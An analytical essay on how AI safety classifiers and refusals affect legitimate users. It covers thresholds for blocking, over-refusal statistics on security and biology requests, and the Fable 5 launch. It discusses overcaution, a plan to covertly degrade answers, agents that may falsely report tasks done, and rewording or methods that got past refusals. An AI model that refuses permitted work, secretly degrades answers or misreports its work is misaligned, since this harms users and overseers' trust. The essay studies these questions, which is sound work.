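# What customers who block, roll back or replace an AI model reveal about excessive caution

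## Why look at departing customers to find out whether a model is too cautious?

In computer security, persistence is malware's ability to start again after the infected machine reboots. Someone cleaning up after a break-in might ask an AI model about a suspicious file, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" Someone who wants their own malware to last longer might ask the same thing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses that question to show how little the wording reveals about what the person intends to do with the answer.

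Even a fairly detailed rulebook can leave it unclear whether a model should refuse a request. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published the categories of cybersecurity request that it wants to block or allow on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It intends to block "high-risk dual use" activities, which are useful for both protecting and attacking systems, and it lists persistence among them. It intends to allow benign activities, including malware reverse engineering, which means taking a malicious program apart to see how it works. The question about the persistence mechanism falls into both categories.

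Answering a request may help an attacker. Developers can study that risk directly by paying people to attack their safeguards, and Anthropic reports thousands of hours of such testing before Fable 5 came out. When a developer refuses, a defender loses some help, possibly at a bad moment. That loss is harder for the developer to study because most of it falls inside other organisations.

If an organisation abandons a model because of its refusals, that decision might show the damage overcaution does. Abandonment here means blocking a model, withholding it from staff, returning to an older version or replacing it. Overcaution means refusing or degrading legitimate requests more than the harm prevented justifies. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity in 2026, where defenders, attackers and penetration testers (people a company pays to break into its own systems) make much the same requests.

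### How a model comes to refuse

To a customer, a refusal is any outcome in which they don't get the help they asked for. Sometimes the model itself declines because it was trained to. Campbell and colleagues divide these replies into hard refusals ("I can't help with that"); soft refusals, which explain or deflect, perhaps by recommending a professional; and degraded assistance, which is generic guidance without the usable details. Degraded assistance is easy to overlook because the user does get an answer.

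Other refusals come from a separate filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an interaction and stop the main model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. On a later model, Claude Opus 5, these checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A user can therefore set one off with text they never typed, such as the intruder's commands that an analyst routinely pastes in as part of the job.

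A classifier can let a harmful request through (a false negative) or block a legitimate one (a false positive). Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so how strict to make it depends on how bad each error is. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. So Anthropic chose to accept a good part of the model's false positives. Others look more like plain error. For example, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's safeguards in launch week. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal reply.

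That writer encountered a fallback, which automatically hands a blocked request to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued at launch that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal, and said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes people who never ask about security or biology, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for a team that makes such requests all day.

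A fallback can also affect more than one answer. On Opus 5, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and Anthropic warns that it may fall back again if the conversation still contains the original request. Companies that build the model into their own software have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops and returns a code giving the reason.

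All of this assumes a hosted model, which its developer or a cloud company runs and customers use over the internet under the provider's rules. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Open-weight models can also refuse requests, because they keep their training when downloaded, but they run without a provider's classifier, and a determined owner can train the refusals away. A customer with the hardware and staff to run an open-weight model can therefore switch to one if a hosted model refuses its requests.

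### The forms abandonment takes

Abandonment runs from something a worker does in a minute to something a board decides. The table goes roughly from mild to severe.

| What the organisation does | What it gives up | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request and tries again | A few minutes | Two similar requests in a row |
| Returns to an older version, or stays on it (rollback) | The newer model's extra ability | An account that still pays, with its use on the old model |
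| Sends one kind of task to another model | The convenience of a single system | A small dip, or nothing noticeable |
| Blocks the model for all staff | Every use, including the ones that worked | A sudden stop |
| Changes supplier | The tools, prompts and tests it built around the old model | A closed account |
| Never adopts the model | Whatever the model would have done for it | Nothing |

Users who try again after a refusal have barely abandoned the model, and trying again often works. In one example from Campbell and colleagues, a user asked an open-weight model for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train students for a security competition. The model declined, but when the researchers had the request reworded to remove the signs that it was for an authorised exercise, the same model gave a full answer. A person can reword a refused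 request, but an agent, meaning a model that works through a long job unattended, may not be able to. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent will fail silently and report the task as done.

Rollback is hard to interpret for a different reason. A fallback triggered by the developer's own classifiers also moves work onto an older model, and on Opus 5 the conversation then stays there. Rising use of an older model could therefore come from customers choosing it or from classifiers triggering fallbacks.

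The severity of a customer's response is also a poor guide to whether refusals caused it. Refusals cluster in a few kinds of task, so a company that suffers from them has good reason to move only those tasks elsewhere, which barely shows in the developer's figures. A company that bans the model for all staff loses it for coding, drafting and translation as well as for malware analysis, so it probably has a reason other than refusals.

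### What a costly decision adds

Although evidence from departing customers is murky, it is useful mainly because only the customer knows how much time a refusal wasted. A developer can more easily test its model on harmless requests and count the refusals, but that count gives every refusal the same weight. A blocked question about protein and a blocked question in the middle of a break-in each add one to the total, even if the first wasted ten seconds and the second perhaps a night.

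Complaints provide some evidence that a model is too cautious, but they take little effort to make and a developer can interpret them in more than one way. Anthropic defended the strength of Fable 5's safeguards by citing the fact that "many users have complained that they are overly broad." That inference is reasonable up to a point, but it means the same complaint can be treated as a reason to loosen a filter or as evidence that the filter is strong.

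Leaving is different because it costs the customer something. Suppose a model would be worth *u* a year to a company if it never refused the company's legitimate work, and refusals take away *r* of that. The best alternative is worth *v*, and switching costs *s*, spread over the same year. The company does better by leaving when *v* − *s* is greater than *u* − *r*, which is the same as

*r* > *s* + (*u* − *v*).

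Suppose a model is worth $100,000 a year more to a company than its nearest rival when it cooperates, and switching costs $50,000. If the company knows its own interests and leaves anyway, it is losing more than $150,000 a year to refusals, a dollar estimate that no refusal benchmark provides.

If the rival is better by more than the cost of switching, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative and the company leaves even when *r* is zero. The developer then can't infer anything about refusals from its departure. A company that stays may still be losing $149,000 a year. The developer can infer only that the loss is below some limit, which can be very high for a customer with high switching costs.

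*r* measures only the customer's own loss. It leaves out any attacks the same filter stopped elsewhere, so even with a perfect estimate of *r*, we would know how much harm the caution did but not whether it was excessive. Some customers are also attackers, and when one of them gives up on a model, the safeguard has worked.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the source of the standard terms for how people respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Lowenstein (2025) explains the difference with a hamburger. A diner who tells the waitress that it is overcooked has sent a clear message. If the diner just stops coming to the restaurant, the owner can't tell whether the hamburger was the reason.

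Hirschman (1980) thought his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had praised voice too timidly. He called the information from voice "rich and detailed", compared with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". His example was day care for small children, which people had begun to demand before anyone really knew how to provide it well. A provider in that position needs to learn from families, and it learns very little from one that quietly withdraws its child. Safeguards on AI models are in a similar state. Anthropic describes its list of cybersecurity categories as current thinking and asks for criticism of it.

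A supplier that loses customers may not even notice that something is wrong. Hirschman pointed out that if all suppliers are about equally unsatisfactory, unhappy customers may move among them, with each supplier gaining customers as fast as it loses them. Several AI developers with similarly strict filters could lose frustrated security teams to one another for years without a fall in sales.

The same essay corrects Hirschman's assumption in the book that exit is generally free unless loyalty holds the customer back. That is roughly true of detergent, but a firm that buys a specialised input from one of a few suppliers has often spent time and money training the supplier to meet its needs, and has to spend them again if it moves. This makes complaining relatively more attractive. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) reaches a related result with a formal model,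 tested on tweets to the major US airlines, in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets. Only a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models, so one should probably expect many complaints for each departure, and shouldn't take a low number of departures as a sign that customers are content.

The launch of Fable 5 is a fair example of what voice, or open complaint, can achieve. Anthropic had planned to secretly degrade the model's answers when a request seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model. AI researchers found the plan in the launch documents and objected loudly, above all to the secrecy. About a day later, the company changed course and promised that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" (Fortune, 2026), though it did not lift the restriction itself. The critics had told Anthropic exactly what was wrong. Falling sales could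 not have done that and might well have misled everyone, since customers who unknowingly receive degraded answers will conclude that the model is weak and leave for that reason.

A customer can both leave and tell the provider why. After hosted models blocked its analysis of a break-in, the AI company Hugging Face moved that work to an open-weight model and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), told the providers concerned. Departures with a stated reason are far more informative than silent ones, although the reason is still the customer's own account.

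Most customers who stop using a model don't say why, so their leaving may reveal little about whether it was too cautious. Suppose a software company tried Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026 and had stopped using it by mid-July. On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. It returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own account, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. From the start, Anthropic had also kept all traffic for 30 days, which some companies' policies may not allow. The software company might have left because of the refusals, because it found another model during the suspension and saw no reason to return, or because its lawyers objected to the retention rule. The developer's records would look the same in each case, so they can't show how much of the departure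 was due to the model's caution and how much to the customer's own circumstances.

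## When is a safeguard too cautious, and when is it merely strict?

A filter that stops a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one may be worth having if the harmful one would have shut down a hospital. A developer has to compare the harm a safeguard's refusals do with the harm they prevent before calling it too cautious.

### The threshold

For a single request, the comparison takes only elementary decision theory. Let *p* be the chance that the request serves harm. Let *H* be the added loss if the model answers a harmful request, and *C* the loss if it refuses a legitimate one. Answering costs *pH* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so blocking is right when

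*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. A safeguard is too cautious if it blocks requests whose *p* is below the threshold. If it blocks only requests above the threshold, it is merely strict, even if many of them are harmless.

The threshold for refusing a request can be very low. In an invented example where a harmful answer would add $10 million of damage and a wrongly refused customer loses $100, the threshold is a 100/10,000,100, or 1 in 100,001, chance of harm. The developer should then refuse even a request that is 99.998% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 1 in 50,000 chance of a $10 million loss is an expected loss of $200, while refusing costs only about $100 on average.

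Suppose customers start leaving, and their departures show that *C*, the cost of a wrongful refusal, is $2,000, not $100. The threshold for blocking rises to 1 in 5,001. A request with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful has an expected harm of $500. The developer was right to block it under the old estimate but should now allow it.

A customer's decision to abandon a model is therefore evidence about *C*, but almost no evidence about *p* or *H*. If a bank drops a model because its analysts kept hitting refusals, the developer learns something about the value of the analysts' work, but not how many criminals send similar requests or how much damage they would do with the answers. To learn those things, the developer has to investigate misuse and test what its model can do. It also needs the average *C* for the kind of request it blocks, but the customers who leave have probably lost more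 than average.

When *H* is much larger than *C*, the threshold is roughly *C*/*H*, so a twentyfold error in either one changes the threshold about twentyfold. Estimates of *H* for a cyberattack could easily be off by more than that. Good evidence about *C* still helps, but a developer and its critics may agree about what customers lose and still disagree about the threshold by a factor of a hundred because their estimates of *H* differ.

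### What counts as a loss

Both *H* and *C* are differences from what would have happened otherwise. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, answering adds little harm. Anthropic applies this idea to vulnerability finding, the search for security flaws in software. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is much more relaxed about flaws they can.

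*H* also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, a model that helped find it would have given an attacker a large advantage. Today every scanner detects it, so the same help adds nothing. As rival models gain the same abilities, *H* falls and the threshold rises. A filter that was merely strict at launch can then become too cautious within a year without anyone changing it.

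Fallback reduces *C* because a customer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses only the difference between the two models' answers, plus the interruption. That difference is close to nothing for a schoolroom question, but a penetration testing firm that pays for the newer model loses all of that model's advantage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released on September 1, the classifiers fired so consistently in tests of cyber ability that the model performed almost identically to Opus 4.8.

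### What Fable 5 was meant to block

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers were trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at the July return |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), assessing the security of payment networks | Block until better controls can limit access to known good users |
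| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow |

The top category includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits help with both because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. In the terms above, *H* is so large compared with *C* that even a small *p* justifies the prohibition.

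High-risk dual use is harder because *C* is large too. Penetration testers do these tasks every day, but whether a task is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which the text of a request can't prove. The developer therefore has to use the average *p* for everyone who might send that text. That average can be well above the threshold even when *p* for a particular testing firm is practically zero.

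The developer needs a system to estimate which category each request belongs to. Anthropic does this in two stages on Fable 5.1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, along with the probe's result, and determines whether to block it. The developer still has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it, and choosing a strict threshold creates the safety margin.

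### Why block requests that are probably harmless?

Part of the case for a safety margin follows from the threshold, because a request can be "probably benign" and still have a *p* above 1 in 100,001.

Anthropic also gives a reason that the simple formula leaves out. Some people will get slightly past any filter. If the filter's edge is close to the dangerous material, they reach something dangerous. With a wide margin they reach only requests that were very unlikely to do harm anyway. Refusing a harmless request in the margin can therefore prevent harm elsewhere. Call that benefit *m*. Blocking is then right when *pH* + *m* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

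*p* > (*C* − *m*) / (*C* + *H*).

If *m* is greater than *C*, the right-hand side is negative, and the developer should refuse even requests it knows to be harmless. With *C* at $100 and *m* at $150, it should block the whole margin. If *C* is instead $2,000, the threshold rises to about 1 in 5,400, and the developer should probably stop blocking much of the margin. Evidence from departures is most useful in cases like this, where the decision depends on *C*. But the decision also depends on *m*, which an outsider has no good way to estimate.

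The stricter classifier of July 2026 is a difficult case for this reasoning. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same flaws. It described the work as routine defence. By that account, *H* was close to zero and there was little reason to block anything. Anthropic still trained the new classifier, which stopped the reported method in over 99% of cases but produced more false positives in routine coding.

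The tightening makes more sense given the alternative. The report had led to the US export controls that took the model offline in June, and the new classifier was part of Anthropic's response. The extra refusals probably made it possible to bring the whole model back, which helped customers far more than the refusals hurt them. But if so, the July setting reflected what was needed to settle a dispute, and it is weak evidence of where the threshold for a debugging request should be.

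Some users didn't recognise the change as caution. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many people believed in July that Fable 5 had come back "dumber". Within a day, an outside benchmarking firm showed that the model itself was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Another blogger, thezvi, defended the launch safeguards in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Users who were sent to Opus 5% of the time might prefer 1%, thezvi argued, but Anthropic would not have released the model without the safeguards, so they would otherwise have been using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing a strict Fable 5 rather than none, but it doesn't show that the margin was the right size. It gets weaker every month, as Anthropic has more time to do better. thezvi also thought Anthropic should work towards 1% and then 0.1%.

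### The biology update

A developer can use that time to narrow its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and on August 7, 2026 it released a new classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the safeguards started so broad. The model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic judged that it could substantially help someone develop a weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

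When the potential harm is catastrophic, it makes sense to block almost everything. If *H* is $10 billion and *C* is $100, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million. No classifier can be that sure that most questions mentioning a virus are safe. The developer can answer more of them only by getting better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones.

Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it should block and allow. They added detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then used the revised rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could be used for either good or harm. People asking about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework should now see far fewer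 fallbacks, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, so the update did the least for customers in those fields, who had the most to lose from a refusal.

An 85% fall in fallbacks can thus be a much smaller fall in lost value. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 requests were blocked. Of these, 850 were health and homework questions, each costing the user $1, and 150 were research requests, each costing $500. The total loss is $75,850. A new classifier that lets through all 850 everyday questions removes 85% of the fallbacks but only about 1% of the loss. The real reduction in loss may be much larger.

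### Three kinds of lost work

A safeguard can interfere with legitimate work because of a classifier error, the safety margin or the policy itself. These look the same to the customer, but each calls for a different remedy.

| Source of the loss | What went wrong for the customer | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier error | The policy allows the request, and the classifier misjudged it | Ordinary debugging that the classifier mistakes for an attack | Clearer rules, better training data, retraining |
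| Safety margin | The developer knowingly gave up requests like this one | A search for a flaw that any scanner would find | A narrower margin, at the price of more risk |
| Policy | The developer meant to block it | An authorised penetration test | A different rule, or a way to check who is asking |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. Retraining will not help a penetration tester, because a more accurate classifier would recognise and block penetration testing more consistently. Narrowing the margin might let some misjudged debugging requests through, but it would also let through harmful requests near the line, and the classifier would still block harmless requests that it had misclassified as attacks with high confidence.

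It isn't always obvious whether a refusal is an error or the result of a deliberately strict setting. The blocked question about protein in launch week looked like an error, but was more likely the result of Anthropic's choice to launch with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic itself mixes the two when it describes blocks on benign cyber work as "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin." A developer could check whether a slightly less strict setting would have let the request through. If so, the safety margin caused the block. If the classifier blocked the request with high confidence and a careful reader of the policy would have allowed it, the block was an error.

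Fable 5.1 brought a change of each kind. Anthropic changed its policy to let any user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which software usually ships, because people who search binaries are more often attackers without access to the source. It also chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable (apparently than Opus 5), and it reduced errors on plainly defensive work such as secure coding and containing a break-in.

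To measure those errors, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1's safeguards also flagged essentially all the examples in a separate test set of harmful requests. This is a reasonable test of the classifier, but the sample would not include a team that had already given up on Claude and moved its log analysis elsewhere.

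### Better classifiers and looser thresholds

A developer can keep a wide margin and still block fewer harmless requests by improving the classifier. The threshold depends only on *C* and *H*, or on *m* as well if the margin has the protective effect described above. The number of harmless requests blocked at that threshold depends on how well the classifier separates them from harmful ones.

In the first set of figures, *H* was $10 million, *C* was $100 and the threshold was 1 in 100,001. If a crude classifier puts a million coding requests into a single group and 20 of them are harmful, each request has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being harmful. That is above the threshold, so the developer rightly blocks the whole group, including 999,980 legitimate requests.

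A better classifier splits the same million requests into a group of 950,000, of which 1 is harmful, and a group of 50,000, of which 19 are harmful. The chance of harm in the larger group is 1 in 950,000, below the threshold, so the developer answers those requests. In the smaller group it is about 1 in 2,600, so the developer keeps blocking those. Wrongful refusals fall by 95%, to 49,981, with no change to the threshold. One more harmful request gets through, at a cost of $10 million, but customers recover about $95 million of work.

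Now suppose departures show that *C* is $2,000, which raises the threshold to 1 in 5,001. With the crude classifier, the developer should stop blocking the million requests and answer them all, accepting 20 harmful answers. With the better classifier, it should change nothing, because 1 in 2,600 is still above the threshold. Evidence from departing customers can therefore change a developer's decision most when its classifier is poor, while the same departures may be regrettable but no reason to loosen the safeguard when the classifier is good.

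Anthropic's figures for its later models look more like better classification than a looser threshold, although the change of policy on source code makes this harder to judge. For Fable 5.1, Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of its coding tool Claude Code would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing across three of its products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

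The two cyber figures probably can't be multiplied to show that blocks have fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level, because one covers interventions per session in a coding tool and the other covers blocks across several products. The policy for the most affected professionals also didn't change much. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and organisations that want help with such work have to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

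Running one model under two sets of safeguards also measures lost work directly. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are identical apart from their safeguards, yet paddo points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A footnote to Anthropic's results attributed the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since the policy allows such tasks, the lost points must come from classifier error or the safety margin. They measure how much ability the safeguards took away from ordinary technical work, but not what that ability was worth to anyone, so they can't replace an estimate of *C*.

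Sorting refusals in this way requires a clear policy. The question about how a piece of malware persists fits both an allowed category and a blocked one, so if the classifier blocks an analyst who asks it, two careful readers of the policy could disagree about whether that was a mistake. If customers are leaving over questions like this, the developer needs to decide what its rule is before retraining the classifier or adjusting the margin.

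## How often do models refuse legitimate security work?

The fullest public test comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues counted the refusals among 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the competition. They treated every request as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned exercise.

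| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (closing off ways to break in) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |
| With a sign that the user was authorised | 21.8% |
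| Without such a sign | 11.6% |

All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model refuses. They are also based on the wording of the models' replies, whereas many 2026 complaints are about separate classifiers.

The researchers used software to detect refusals by searching each reply for certain phrases. Some, such as "I can't help", are good signs of a refusal, but the list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file may well call it potentially malicious, and good advice on hardening a server may explain what an open port could be used for. The rates for malware analysis and hardening are therefore probably less reliable than the overall rate.

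To check the software, three of the researchers read 200 replies. The software had flagged 50% of them as refusals, but the readers counted only 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That may not follow, because the sample wasn't representative: the software flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset. The software's labels matched the readers' on 80% of the sample, which implies that 65 of the 100 flagged replies were real refusals and that the software missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 replies, the true refusal rate would be 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05, or about 12.3%. The overall figure may be about right because the errors cancel out, even though about a third of the flagged replies weren't refusals.

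An attacker could have made some of the refused requests in the same words, such as the one for a program to try default passwords. A 12.2% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the models were too cautious 12.2% of the time.

### Do certain words trigger refusals?

Campbell and colleagues call security vocabulary the "dominant predictor" of refusal. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of eleven words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of the rest.

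Their own attempt to predict refusals fits badly with this. They trained simple predictors on different facts about each request and measured how often each predictor ranked a refused request as riskier than an answered one. A predictor based only on whether the request contained an offensive word or a sign of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text, scored 0.827.

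Both results can be true if the words are rare. For refusal rates of 30.5% with the words and 11.2% without them to average out at 12.2%, only about 5% of the requests can have contained any of the eleven words. Those would be roughly 120 requests, accounting for 36 of the 291 refusals. A student who typed "exploit" was more likely to be refused, but about seven in eight refusals involved none of these words. Advising defenders to choose their words carefully would therefore have prevented few refusals. The models seem to have reacted to what a request was about, which is consistent with the embedding results.

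The finding on authorisation is more surprising, since students who said they were on the defending team got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign because attackers often fake it. If the second explanation is right, the refusals might be reasonable. Only about 6% of these legitimate requests contained a sign of authorisation. If attackers claim permission more often than that, the claim is evidence of bad intent. The competition data can't show whether they do, because it contains no requests from attackers.

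The percentages also rest on limited evidence. The label "authorised" included requests that merely mentioned "our network" or "competition", and these may have differed from the other requests in more than the claim of authorisation. The refusal rate was 50% for requests with both an offensive word and a sign of authorisation, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

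The researchers also reworded refused requests to remove the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim of authorisation itself made refusal more likely. However, models' answers vary, so some of these requests would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without rewording.

### Tests of 2026 models

Tests of newer models mostly cover other subjects. The website seconds0 tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic exams, and the safeguards blocked 43 (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions were in biology, chemistry and medicine, and included all 15 on high-school biology. The safeguards blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test provides little evidence about security work. It mostly measured Anthropic's launch policy on biology,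 although seconds0 describes the result as a misfire.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also kept several organisations that test models' abilities from fully evaluating Fable 5, because requests kept falling back to a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Unlike real traffic, benchmark tasks are known to be harmless, but they are not a representative sample of a security team's work.

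Anthropic published its own security tests at launch. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, and an outside partner found that the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests. These results measure false negatives, meaning harmful requests that get through, so a classifier that blocked every message about computers, including legitimate ones, would have scored just as well.

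The closest thing to a 2026 version of the competition study is Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on purely defensive sessions.

### Which requests should a model refuse?

To count excessive refusals, a tester needs a way to decide which refusals were justified. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each request on five properties. Most of the team work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

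| Property | What the rater judges | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | A novice's to that of someone with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
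| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

A model that scans private code for common security flaws contributes little to an attack. If the user also wants a working exploit for each flaw, the model would be doing the main technical work. If the user then wants it to find vulnerable targets on the internet and attack them, it would be doing nearly everything.

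The framework also helps with questions about persistence. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk, fairly simple and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request as medium risk, quite uncommon and requiring expert knowledge. A developer could sensibly have its model answer the first request and refuse the second.

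Raters ignore what users say about their intentions. Linder and colleagues show why with two requests to search cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the activity logs. Only the introductions differed, but three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. Attackers can easily write a harmless introduction, so a stated good purpose deserves little weight. A stated bad purpose deserves more, because hardly anyone falsely admits to planning a crime. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent even for users it has approved for security work, which seems right.

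For the threshold, the first three properties help to estimate *H*, the harm from answering an attacker, and defensive benefit helps to estimate *C*, the loss from refusing a legitimate user. The fifth, frequency of legitimate use, is only half of what a developer needs to estimate *p*, the chance that a request will be used for harm, because a request that is rare among defenders may be even rarer among attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the frequency of illegitimate use in future. They also found the frequency ratings highly subjective, because experts relied on their own careers, and recommend using real data instead.

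The framework lets the developer choose what to refuse, and the developer can choose badly. Under a highly restrictive policy in the paper, a model answers only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse the Windows question, which the experts rated as having negligible defensive benefit, even though administrators have ordinary reasons to ask it. But a critic could see which rule caused the refusal and dispute that rule. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker could split an attack into steps that each look minor.

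### What the published block rates count

Unlike outside testers, developers can see real traffic. Three figures have circulated for Fable 5: under 5% of sessions, 0.05% of queries and 0.03% of traffic.

The 5% figure comes from Anthropic's launch post. It is the share of sessions in which the safeguards triggered at least once, whether for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Because it covers all three areas and includes attackers whom the classifiers rightly blocked, it is neither a rate for security work nor a false positive rate. It also leaves out requests that the model itself declined.

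Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* attributes the 0.05% figure to Anthropic, but the launch post doesn't contain it. The figure may be a slip, since 5% written as a decimal is 0.05. Both figures could also be true. If sessions averaged 100 queries, and 5% of sessions had one blocked query each, the safeguards would have blocked 0.05% of queries.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports the 0.03% figure as Anthropic's estimate of the traffic affected by its limits on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. The figure does not cover security work. Anthropic had at first planned to hide these limits from users.

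Even the smallest of these numbers would be compatible with constant refusals for a security team. Take the 0.05% figure and suppose that Fable 5 receives 10 million queries, so that the safeguards block 5,000. Security teams send 10,000 of the queries, or 0.1%, and 3,000 of the blocks fall on them. The safeguards then block 30% of the security teams' queries and about 0.02% of everyone else's. In general,

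group's block rate = overall block rate × (group's share of blocks ÷ group's share of traffic).

In this example, the rate is 0.05% × (60% ÷ 0.1%) = 30%. The traffic shares are invented, but the real ones could easily be as uneven, because the classifiers are designed to detect security work. The 5% figure has the same limitation. If security teams account for 2% of sessions, every one of their sessions could trigger a fallback and the average could still be below 5%.

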